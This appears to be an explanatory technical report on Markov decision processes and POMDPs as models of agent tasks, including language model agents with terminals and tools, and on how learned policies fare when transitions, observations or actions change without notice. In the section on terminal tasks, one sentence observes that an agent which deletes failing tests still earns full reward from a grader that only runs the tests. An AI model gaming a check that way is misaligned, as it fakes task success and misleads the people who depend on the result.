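# Markov decision processes as a model of agent tasks, and what happens to learned policies when transition structure changes

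## States, actions, transitions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent makes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The agent may be a robot, a backgammon program, or a firm choosing which customers to send a catalogue. The model describes the task by the situations the agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and a number that scores the result. The MDP is the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward.

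Markov decision processes come from 1950s operations research, which applied mathematics to planning problems in industry and the military. Bellman analysed their long-run behaviour in *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), using the inspection and repair of an unreliable machine as his example. Howard's book on the subject, *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT.

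### The parts of the model

An MDP has five parts. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by the first four and introduce the fifth when they discuss the agent's objective.

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- P is the transition function: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
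- R is the reward function: R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ under action a.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

A robot at location A has to reach a goal. It can try a door, which opens with probability p = 0.8 and leads to the goal. If the door stays shut, the robot remains at A and has used up a step. It can instead take a detour through two rooms, D1 and D2, which always reaches the goal on the third step. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

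| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | try the door | goal | 0.8 | 1 |
| A | try the door | A | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | take the detour | D1 | 1 | 0 |
| D1 | go on | D2 | 1 | 0 |
| D2 | go on | goal | 1 | 1 |
| goal | (any) | goal | 1 | 0 |

The last row is a convention that lets the same mathematics describe tasks that end and tasks that run forever. Under this convention, the final state of a task that ends leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on.

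Kaelbling and colleagues attach the expected reward to the state and action alone, so trying the door would have a reward of 0.8. Attaching the reward to the arrival instead gives the same values, but p then appears only in the transition function. If the door gets worse, the reward function doesn't have to change.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so knowing how the robot reached A does not improve the prediction. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, call this a restriction on the state, not on the process. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* give an example from classical mechanics, where the positions and momenta of a body, together with the forces on it, are enough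 to predict its motion. If each push loosened the robot's door a little, "at A" would no longer be an adequate state, and the modeler would need states such as "at A after three pushes". This repair is always possible in principle, since the state can in the worst case be the entire history, but it makes the set of states much larger.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability π(a | s) for each action. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. A history-dependent policy may also use earlier states and actions, as in the robot's policy "try the door, and after one failure take the detour". Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, begins by defining a policy as a whole sequence of decisions, then argues that this definition requires too much. The number of possible sequences quickly becomes unmanageable, and comparing them all is close to impossible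 when chance intervenes at every stage. An agent that knows at each moment what to do in the current state doesn't need the whole sequence in advance.

### Value and the Bellman equations

The value of a policy in a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards received from there on. A reward on step k has weight γ^(k−1), so a reward on the first step counts in full and later ones count less. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. As Kaelbling and colleagues mention, this value also equals the expected undiscounted total reward in a task that breaks off after each step with probability 1 − γ. For the robot, γ = 0.9 corresponds to a battery with a one in ten chance of dying after each step. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a policy's value is the probability that the robot gets there before the battery dies.

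Adding up infinitely many future rewards would be hopeless work if each had to be computed separately. The Bellman equation avoids it by tying the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow:

```
Vπ(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Vπ(s′) ]
```

The value of a state under a policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. This gives one linear equation per state, and when the discount factor γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution.

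For the policy that always tries the door, write V for its value at A. With probability p the robot gets its reward at once. With probability 1 − p it is back at A one step later, where the same policy is again worth V:

```
V = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.9 · V
V = p / (1 − 0.9 (1 − p)) = 0.8 / 0.82 = 0.976
```

The detour gives its reward on the third step, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The door is clearly better, and would still be better if p were much lower. The door beats the detour when p / (0.1 + 0.9p) > 0.81, which rearranges to 0.271p > 0.081, or p above about 0.299. The robot's correct choice therefore depends only on whether p is above this threshold.

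The second Bellman equation describes the best achievable value, which carries an asterisk. It replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum over all the actions available:

```
V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ]
```

At A, trying the door once and then acting as well as possible is worth 0.976, while taking the detour is worth 0.81. The optimal value at A is the larger of the two, 0.976. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest value in every state. Looking one step ahead is enough to find that action, since the value of the next state already accounts for everything that may come after it.

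### Why the robot needs no memory

It is not obvious that the best policy should be memoryless, since ignoring failed attempts seems stupid. People who have pushed a door twice without opening it start looking for another way in.

If one robot has just arrived at A and another has failed at the door there five times, the Markov property implies that any plan they could follow from now on has the same chances of success for both. The best plan for one is therefore also best for the other, so both can follow it. Bellman's principle of optimality expresses the same idea: whatever the first decisions were, the remaining ones must form an optimal policy for the state that resulted. "Try once, then take the detour" is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.946, less than the 0.976 for continuing to push. People give up on doors because they learn about the door from their failures, but this robot's door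 has a known p of 0.8, so there is nothing to learn from a failure.

With a fixed deadline, the best action can depend on how many steps are left. If p were below 0.299, the detour would be the right choice with three or more steps left, but with one or two left it could not arrive in time, and only the door could yield a reward. Under discounting without a deadline, the expected time remaining is the same at every step, as it is for the robot with the unreliable battery, so there is no reason to choose a different action in the same state as time passes. Kaelbling and colleagues credit Howard with proving that a single memoryless policy is then optimal from every starting state.

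All of this assumes a visible state, a correct P and a P that stays the same.

### When the state is hidden

The assumption that the agent knows the full state often fails. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan wrote in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that reinforcement learning theory covered only MDPs, while in many real tasks the learner knows the state incompletely. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner and whose wheels sometimes carry it too far. A language model agent using a web browser is in a similar position, since it sees pages but not the databases behind them.

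A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a set of observations and an observation function O, where O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The state still changes according to P, but the agent receives only the observations.

The door example becomes a POMDP if the robot can't observe the door's condition. Suppose the door is permanently locked with probability 0.1, and otherwise opens on each try with probability 0.8, as before. A full state is now a pair, such as "at A, door locked", but the robot observes only its location. The door's condition is an example of a context, a hidden variable that determines which transition function applies.

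The robot now does better with memory. Always trying the door yields 0.976 if the door is sound and nothing if somebody has locked it, for an average of 0.878. Always taking the detour still yields 0.81. A memoryless robot can do somewhat better by acting at random. If it tries the door with probability 0.87 each time it is at A, and otherwise sets off on the detour, its value is 0.904, because it will not push a locked door forever. The best policy tries the door twice and then takes the detour, for a value of 0.939. The robot observes "at A" at all three decisions but acts differently at the third, so no rule from the current observation to an action can reproduce this policy. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point about their office robot. If it maps observations directly to actions, it does the same thing in every place that looks alike. Randomness helps a little, but really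 effective behaviour requires memory.

What the robot has to remember is less than its whole history. It can keep a belief, b, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, and revise it after every step. If the agent held the belief b, took action a and observed o, its new belief in a state s′ is

```
b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)
```

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Bayes' rule then updates these predictions. The factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator, the total probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

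After one failed attempt at the door, the robot is still at A. The joint probability of a sound door and a failed attempt is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and that of a locked door and a failed attempt is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Dividing 0.18 by the total, 0.28, gives a belief of 0.643 that the door is sound. A second failure lowers this belief to 0.265. Trying again before taking the detour is worthwhile only while the belief is above about 0.374, so the robot stops after two attempts.

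Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which the agent is uncertain of its own position. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a wall stops any move that would leave the row. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, those probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is in square 4, although no observation has distinguished that square from squares 1 and 2. The probabilities of squares 1 and 2 never reach zero, because any of the moves might have failed.

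Once the agent has computed its belief correctly, it can discard the history, because no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its estimate of the state. The beliefs therefore obey the Markov property, and a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. The result about memoryless policies also applies to this new MDP, so the best action depends on the history only through the belief. The new MDP is much harder to solve, because even two hidden states give a continuum of possible beliefs.

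A POMDP does not need a separate category for actions that gather information. Pushing the door is both an attempt to get through and a test of the lock, and the value of pushing includes both. A robot that could see the door's condition would push an unlocked door and walk around a locked one, for an average value of 0.959. A robot that cannot see the condition but makes the best use of its memory gets 0.939. The difference of 0.020 is the most value the robot should give up to learn the door's condition before it starts.

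The belief update uses P and O as inputs. Kaelbling and colleagues state that an agent's beliefs match the true probabilities because its state estimator contains a correct model of transitions and observations. If the robot had assigned zero probability to the door being locked, no number of failures could have raised that probability, because the formula multiplies the old belief, which was zero.

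### Planning and learning

An agent or its designers can arrive at a policy in two ways. Planning starts from a known P and computes the policy before the agent acts. Value iteration, the simplest method, starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies the optimal Bellman equation. For the robot at A, the successive values are 0.8, 0.944, 0.970 and 0.975, close to the exact 0.976. The policy often stops changing before the values do. In this example, trying the door has the highest estimated value from the first round.

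Howard (2002) recalled coming to the subject through a planning problem at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which wanted to know which customers should get its catalogues. The model had about 50 states, with one transition per season, and the reward was the profit from the transition less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The transition probabilities came from special runs of the firm's addressing-machine records. Value iteration produced a policy that gave up some immediate profit for better future states, and the predicted gain was a few percent, or several million dollars a year. The experience led Howard to look for a more direct method, and he found policy iteration, which computes the value of a complete policy, changes the action in each state where another would do better, and repeats.

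Sears could estimate P from its records, and its problem had only 50 states. The rules of backgammon are fully known, but the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take thousands of years on the computers of their day. For other tasks, nobody can write P down.

An agent can learn from experience without an explicit P, by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. Suppose a robot at A keeps trying the door and averages its discounted rewards. 80% of its runs yield 1, another 16% yield 0.9, about 3% yield 0.81, and so on, and the average settles at 0.976. Doing the same for the detour gives 0.81. These two averages are the robot's action values at A, meaning the expected discounted reward for taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards. To act well, the robot only has to choose the action with the larger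 value.

Neither number is p, the probability that the door opens. The figure of 0.976 is right only for a door that opens eight times in ten, but the robot has no record of how often the door opens and cannot work out the value for a different door. Sutton and Barto count this as an advantage of action values, which store the results of looking ahead so that the agent can choose optimally without knowing the environment's dynamics. The advantage holds as long as the dynamics stay the same. If p changes, a planner that learns the new value can repeat its calculation, but the learner has stored only the old results. The rest of this report examines what happens to a policy when P changes after learning and nobody tells the agent.

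## How a real agent task is written as a decision process

In the example of the robot and the door, the states, actions and probabilities were given. For a computer with a command line, or a shop's order system, someone has to define them, and two competent people can define them differently for the same job. Their choices determine what belongs to the transition function P, and therefore what counts as a change in P.

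### A terminal task, element by element

Suppose a language model agent with access to a terminal is told to make a project's tests pass. The tests fail because a library is missing. The agent can request the library from the company's package server with one command, but the server is overloaded, so each request succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent can instead download the source code, compile it and install the result, which takes three commands that always work. This problem has the same structure as the door and the detour, with commands in place of steps, so repeating the request has a value of 0.976 and building from source has a value of 0.81.

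*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) specifies the same elements for agents that talk to a user and call software tools. The right-hand column follows the paper's description.

| Element | Terminal task | Tool task with a user |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | files, installed packages, permissions | database contents, the user's preferences |
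| Actions | commands | replies to the user, tool calls |
| Observations | the text that a command prints | the user's messages, tool output |
| Transitions | what the operating system and the server do with a command | how the environment changes after a reply or a tool call |
| Reward | 1 if the tests pass at the end, otherwise 0 | hard to obtain without a reference answer or human feedback |

Several of these entries could have been different. P contains 0.8 only because the table leaves the server's load out of the state. A modeller who included the number of waiting requests could predict most failures, and the probabilities in P would then be close to 0 or 1. A wrapper between the agent and the server that silently repeats a failed request once would raise 0.8 to 0.96 without any change to the server.

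The observation function is also open to choice. Suppose, as with the locked door, that the agent's account has a 0.1 probability of lacking permission to use the server. If the server prints the same error for "busy" and "forbidden", the best policy is still two requests and then a build, with a value of 0.939. If the two messages differ and nothing else changes, the agent knows after one failure which case it is in, and the best value rises to 0.951.

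The reward depends on what the grader checks. If the grader only runs the tests, an agent that deletes the failing tests also gets a reward of 1.

### The history as the policy's input

Papers on language model agents commonly use the POMDP form because the agent can't observe the disk directly. Commands can change files without mentioning them in their output, and the agent sees a file's contents only when a command prints them. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) add in *PABU* that the agent also has no access to the reward while it works. Their reward function covers only the final state.

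Updating a belief requires P and O, which nobody can write down for an operating system and a company network. A language model can read text, so developers instead give it the instruction followed by every command and output in order. Abichandani and colleagues treat this history as the state of a new MDP, in which each step appends the latest action and observation, so the Markov property holds by construction. They call the history a belief state, which stretches the term, because the history contains the evidence for a belief and the language model still has to do the inference.

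The robot at A could average the results of many attempts from the same state. An agent whose state is its history can rarely do this. The history only grows, so the agent never returns to an earlier state within a task, and it rarely meets the same state in two different tasks. What it learns has to carry over between texts that are similar but not identical.

The history that the model receives may also be incomplete. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) study an agent that crosses a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. It observes only the four neighbouring cells, but the cells it observed earlier remain in memory. They also use WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model receives the shopping instruction, its past actions, the current page and the available actions, but not the prices on pages it has left. If such a price matters later, the input is not a Markov state,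 even though it includes the past actions.

Long tasks force such omissions because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is finite. Suppose the window holds only the latest command and its output, and the account may lack permission, as before. The next request succeeds with probability 0.514 after one failure and 0.212 after two. The agent's input is identical in both situations, so it does not have the Markov property. The agent can no longer follow the policy of requesting twice and then building. Its best option is to choose at random, after any failure, whether to request again, which gives a value of about 0.930, compared with 0.939 with full memory. The loss is small here because the missing fact is worth little, but forgetting a file path could make the whole task fail.

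Dropping the right text can also help. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep the user's request, the current stage of progress, the actions tried in that stage, the actions available and a small selection of past observations. Across eight environments it completed 81.0% of tasks, which they report as a 23.9% improvement on earlier models that used the full history. The average number of steps fell from 13.0 to 9.5. Their training method also replaced unproductive actions in the examples with productive ones, so the comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter memory. However, their ablations, which remove one component at a time, support selective retention as a necessary part of the method.

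Even a good rule for what to remember depends on an assumption about P, the transition function. Jiang and colleagues record attempted actions to prevent redundant retries. This makes sense for software that gives the same answer every time, but when a server fails one request in five, the best policy is to retry failed requests.

### One decision per token or per turn

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A modeller can treat each token as an action, or treat everything the model writes before the environment responds as one action, called a turn. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, describe a turn as reasoning followed by the action that the environment executes. The probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so both descriptions fit the same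 agent.

The two formulations differ in which transitions involve the environment. With one decision per token, almost every transition just adds a token to the text, so its outcome is certain and no change to the package server can alter it. The server affects only the transition at the token that completes the command. With one decision per turn, every transition depends on the software.

An episode of twenty 500-token turns also has 20 decisions if each turn is an action, but 10,000 if each token is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 possible actions per token and 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible turns of that length. The modeller also has to convert the discount factor. A factor of 0.9 per turn corresponds to about 0.99979 per token, whereas 0.9 per token would multiply a reward one turn away by roughly 10⁻²³.

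Szot and colleagues needed their agents to explore, but adding randomness to the choice of action tokens often produced actions with the same result, such as taps at different points on one button. They instead added the randomness to a short strategy written at the start of each turn. To measure whether two runs of an agent agree, Abichandani and colleagues compare whole actions by meaning, so two calls to the same tool with equivalent arguments count as the same action even if they are phrased differently. For questions about P, the turn is usually a better unit than the token, because the environment responds once per turn.

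### What software defaults do to an Atari game

Castro (2025) shows in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that much depends on the modeller even for video games, which look easier to model because the rules are fixed and the program is available. Researchers run Atari 2600 games through the Arcade Learning Environment, which passes joystick actions to an emulator of the console and returns screens and scores. The obvious mapping treats the screens as states, the joystick positions as actions and the emulator as the transition function.

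This mapping fails because a single screen doesn't show the full state. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, one image shows the ball's position but not its direction. The standard software repeats each action for four frames, merges the last two frames into one image and gives the agent the four most recent images together. The agent is therefore acting on a short history, and Castro concludes that researchers should treat the environment as a POMDP. In his experiments, the performance of DQN, a widely used algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, changed a great deal with the number of frames stacked or skipped. The stacking result is good evidence for his conclusion. The skipping result is weaker evidence, because skipping frames also changes how often the agent can act, which could affect performance even if the agent saw the full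 state.

The emulator is deterministic, and researchers add much of the randomness in these games. They start each game with a random number of idle actions. By default, the environment also repeats the previous action with probability 0.25, which makes the previous action part of the state. Common libraries also clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so the agent can't distinguish a gain of 1 from a gain of 1,000.

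The default rule for ending an episode can change the transitions themselves. In games that give the player several lives, Gymnasium and Dopamine end an episode when the game is over, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 by default end it whenever the player loses a life. The emulator runs the same game in both cases, but under the second setting the agent experiences a lost life as a transition to a terminal state, from which it can get no further reward. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) explains that this makes the agent averse to risk.

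Such a setting can reverse a decision, as in the example of the robot's door. If the software ended the episode after every failed push, trying the door would be worth 0.8 instead of 0.976, just below the detour's 0.81, so the robot would learn to take the detour. At the real door, a failed push uses only one step, so taking the detour is worth 0.166 less than trying the door.

Castro compared DQN with and without the life-loss setting, using five runs of each, and says the effect can be large. He shows learning curves but gives no summary figure. Older experiments suggest that no single figure could summarize the effect, because even its direction varies between games. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, found that ending episodes at a lost life made DQN learn Breakout much faster, although the agent without this setting reached similar scores about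 halfway through training, with more variance. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the agent with the setting stayed well ahead throughout. *Dopamine* (2018), the paper on the library of that name, reports that the setting improves performance in some simpler games but warns that it can harm performance in others, where the agent can't learn the full consequences of losing a life.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested a variant in which the game continues after a lost life but the learning algorithm records a terminal state, and concludes that scores with and without this life-loss information are not comparable. A published Atari score is therefore weak evidence about an algorithm unless the reader knows which setting produced it.

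### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Some tasks have goals that no such reward can express, even when the modeller has described the transitions and observations perfectly.

Suppose an agent edits two files in turn and indents each with either tabs or spaces. Either will do, but the files must match. Let the state be simply the file that the agent is editing. The value of a policy is then the reward for its choice in the first file plus the discounted reward for its choice in the second. Whatever the rewards are,

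```
V(tabs, tabs) + V(spaces, spaces) = V(tabs, spaces) + V(spaces, tabs)
```

because each side contains the same four terms. If both matching policies had higher values than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger. No choice of rewards can achieve that.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this case, where an agent must take opposite actions in two states. Another of their examples is always moving in the same direction on a grid. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function for a task in a finite environment or establishes that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tried. Because people don't choose the tasks they want done at random, these results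 are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

They prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments with the same states and actions even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which transition function P will apply may therefore be unable to write a correct reward function in advance.

A larger state can solve this problem. If the state also records how the agent indented the first file, the reward can depend on whether the second file matches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) cites follow-up work by Abel and others that resolves the two-state case by constructing a larger state. In a terminal task, the state often already includes this information, because the files are part of the hidden state and the grader can read both at the end.

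Bowling and colleagues apply the same remedy to an agent that should earn a high reward with little variance. The agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the best choice is whichever reward it did not receive first, so that the total is always 1. A memoryless policy can make that choice only if the state includes the first reward.

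The number of possible states grows with the amount of history each state has to record. To check that twenty files use the same indentation, the state only has to record whether the agent has so far used tabs, spaces or a mixture. A complete record of twenty choices between tabs and spaces has about a million possible values. Bowling and colleagues note that when the reward depends on the entire history, computing it generally requires complete memory, which a bounded agent or observer may not have. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, given how the number of histories grows with their length.

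Even this repair does not work for some goals, such as "solve as many tasks as possible, but delete a user's file in at most 1% of runs". Whether one deletion is acceptable depends on how often deletions happen in other runs, so no method of scoring runs individually can rank the policies correctly, even with a complete record of each run. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint on an average can violate independence and continuity, two axioms that preferences must satisfy for an expected score to represent them.

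*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. "Never do anything that you can't undo" is a modal instruction. A designer who knew P could penalize every irreversible step, but the list of those steps would be wrong as soon as P changed.

### Other agents inside the transition function

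An MDP has one agent. Everyone else is part of the environment, and their behaviour appears only in the probabilities. In the tool task, the user's preferences are part of the hidden state and the user's messages are observations. The package server's probability of 0.8 summarises other people's requests.

This summary is adequate as long as those people respond only to the current state and keep their habits. If a colleague works on the same files and remembers what the agent did yesterday, the state has to include that memory. If the colleague also learns from the agent's behaviour, the state must also include whatever determines the colleague's next response. Enlarging the state this way can restore a fixed P in theory, but the modeller has to guess how the colleague thinks, and the agent has to infer more from the same few lines of output.

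## How an environment's regularities are encoded, and the ways they can change

The transition function P gives a probability for each combination of state, action and next state. A rule that people would use to describe the environment, such as "the key opens the chest", appears in P only as a pattern across many of these probabilities, so changing one rule changes many of them at once.

### One rule, many transitions

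Suppose twenty yes/no variables describe a house: whether the agent is at the chest, whether it has the key, whether the chest is open, whether the kitchen light is on, and so on. They give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. For a single action, such as turning the key, the full table of P has an entry for every pair of a state and a next state, which makes 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², entries.

Most of this table is redundant, because the kitchen light has no effect on the chest. A factored MDP replaces it with a small table for each variable. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, write the transition probability as a product:

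```
P(s′ | s, a) = Π_i P_i(s′_i | parents_i(s), a)
```

Here s′_i is the next value of variable i, and its parents are the current variables that directly affect it. Three yes/no parents have eight combinations, and each needs one number, the probability that the variable will be "yes" at the next step. If each of the 20 variables has three parents, the whole table for an action shrinks to 20 × 8 = 160 numbers.

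The chest's parents are its present condition, the agent's position and the key. An open chest stays open, and a closed one opens only if the agent is there with the key, with a probability of, say, 0.95. That one number encodes the rule for opening the chest. If somebody replaces the lock, it drops to 0 and the other 159 numbers stay the same. In the full table, the new lock changes the transitions of 2¹⁷ = 131,072 states, one for each combination of values of the 17 variables that don't affect the chest.

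The product form assumes that, given the current state, the variables change independently of each other. A lamp inside the chest that comes on as the lid opens would violate this assumption, although Guestrin and colleagues can handle such cases by letting one variable depend on another within the same step. The saving also depends on each variable having few parents. If every variable depended on all twenty, the tables would need about 21 million numbers.

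Different actions can share most of their tables. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) gives each variable a default behaviour, which an action overrides only if it affects that variable directly. Guestrin and colleagues describe an administrator who maintains computers in a ring. A working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works, but only 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. Rebooting a machine changes only that machine's table. Four machines have 16 states and 256 transition entries per action, but the factored form needs only 16 numbers.

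A compact P doesn't guarantee compact values. In the ring, a machine's condition after one step depends on two machines, after two steps on three, and after three steps on all four. The value of a state covers all future steps, so it can depend on the whole ring. Guestrin and colleagues warn that exact solutions can therefore remain intractable, since the standard methods store a value for every state. In an agent that has learned such values, the lock affects a huge number of them, even though the lock itself is one number.

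### Do real changes affect only a few mechanisms?

Replacing a lock changes only one thing, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) proposes that such limited changes are typical. Its sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually alter only some of the causal mechanisms behind it. A mechanism here is the probability of a variable given its direct causes, like the chest's small table.

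One example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that predicts temperature from altitude can therefore carry over between them. A model that infers altitude from temperature may not, because it also depends on how common each altitude is.

The robot's door gives a numerical example of the same asymmetry. If the probability that somebody has locked it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, only that number changes in the causal description. The reverse description starts with the probability that a push succeeds, then gives the probability that the door is locked given the result. There, the probability of success falls from 0.72 to 0.56, and the probability that the door is locked after a failed push rises from 0.357 to 0.682. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under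 the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves for two variables in general that if either causal mechanism changes, both parts of the reverse description change, unless the effects happen to cancel exactly.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) argues that adaptation should require little retraining if the hypothesis is true, because a causal model needs repairs only in the parts a change affects, while a model with the wrong structure may need retraining throughout.

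The support for the hypothesis is mostly theoretical. Schölkopf and colleagues derive it from the principle that causal mechanisms neither influence nor carry information about one another. This makes it plausible that a change in one mechanism will leave the others alone, but it doesn't limit how many change at the same time for separate reasons. Suppose each of the house's 20 mechanisms has a 2% chance of changing in any week. On average, 0.4 of them change each week, which is sparse. After a year, about 13 will have changed at least once. Perry and colleagues find a related problem when combining data from many environments. Any two environments may differ in only a few mechanisms, but nearly all the mechanisms can vary across the whole collection, so Perry and colleagues compare environments in pairs.

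Later work tends to assume sparsity instead of measuring it. Perry and colleagues' formal assumption requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one doesn't, so a change in 19 of 20 mechanisms would count as sparse. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that any given mechanism differs between two contexts with a probability below one half. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses a prior that favours small probabilities of change. These assumptions are reasonable for building a method, but a method that works under them does not show how often real changes are sparse.

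The answer also depends on the choice of variables. A new camera setting may change every pixel in an image even though only one physical mechanism has changed. A software release, by contrast, can change a server's address, login procedure and error messages at once. The hypothesis is most useful when a modeller already has good causal variables, and Schölkopf and colleagues regard finding them as a central unsolved problem.

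### A lamp that sticks on green

An environment also has regularities in what the agent observes. For example, a lamp beside the robot's door might be wired to the lock so that it is green when the door is unlocked and red when it is locked, without affecting the door. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) gives each observed feature its own small table, as it does each state variable. The lamp's table holds two numbers, the probability of green when the door is unlocked (1) and when it is locked (0).

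By pushing on green and taking the detour on red, the robot gets 0.959, the same value as a robot that can see the door's condition.

Now the lamp sticks on green, so the probability of green for a locked door goes from 0 to 1. The transition function P has not changed, so the door opens as often as before and the detour still works. But when the door is locked, the robot now pushes it until the battery dies, and the value in that case falls from 0.81 to 0. The average value falls to 0.878. The best policy is now to ignore the lamp, push twice and then take the detour, which has an average value of 0.939. Regret is the value of the best policy for the current environment minus the value of the policy the agent follows, so the original policy has a regret of 0.061.

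If the lamp had stuck on red, the robot would always take the detour, for a value of 0.81 and a regret of 0.129. This fault loses more value on average than the other one, even though the robot never gets stuck. The robot also never pushes the door, so it gets no evidence that the lamp is wrong.

The robot can't always tell a broken sensor from a broken door. Suppose it does its task once a day. In one building, somebody locks the door on one day in ten, and the lamp is stuck on green. In another, the lamp works and nobody locks the door any more, but on one day in ten a rusty hinge jams the door for the whole day, which the lamp doesn't register. In both buildings the robot sees a green light every day. On nine days in ten its pushes succeed 80% of the time, and on the rest they always fail. Every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both buildings, so the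 robot can't tell which one it is in, however many times it pushes the door.

The robot doesn't need to distinguish the two buildings to reach its goal, because pushing twice and then taking the detour is best in both. The difference matters to whoever has to repair the fault, and for other tasks. For example, a second robot that uses the lamp to check whether the building is secure would have a problem only in the first building.

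### Where a change can occur

An undisclosed change is a change in the transition or observation function that nobody tells the agent about. A task's available actions or starting state can also change.

| What changes | Robot | Terminal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transition function | the door opens less often | the package server rejects more requests |
| Observation function | the lamp sticks on green | the server prints "busy" after every failure |
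| Available actions | a builder adds a second door | an administrator removes the compiler |
| Starting states | somebody locks the door more often before the task | more projects begin without the necessary permission |

Removing an action is equivalent to changing P so that the action has no effect. Adding an action leaves the old policy's performance unchanged, but can make a better policy possible. Suppose that in the original example, where nobody locks the door, a builder installs a second door that always opens, and that using it is worth 1. The robot keeps pushing the old door, which is worth 0.976, so its regret rises from 0 to 0.024 even though its experience doesn't change.

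If the agent can see the full state and its policy is optimal from every state, the policy stays optimal when the starting states change. If part of the state is hidden, the policy may no longer be optimal, because the starting probabilities are the agent's initial belief. For example, if the robot has no lamp and somebody now locks the door half the time, the best policy is to push once and then take the detour, which has a value of 0.837. The old policy of pushing twice has a value of 0.813.

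Faults in the agent's own body also change the transition function P. A worn wheel changes what happens after a command to move, and the MDP has no separate component for such faults. Replacing the language model inside an agent, however, changes the policy rather than P.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) combines several of these changes in a grid game. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the nearby squares and misreads some of them. Every 25 steps, a hidden "weather" variable can change how reliable the agent's actions are and how much energy they use. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities drift, so that it slips more often or needs more energy to look around. With all of these conditions active, the best success rate among five language models was 50% on the smallest grid,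 42% on the middle one and 38% on the largest.

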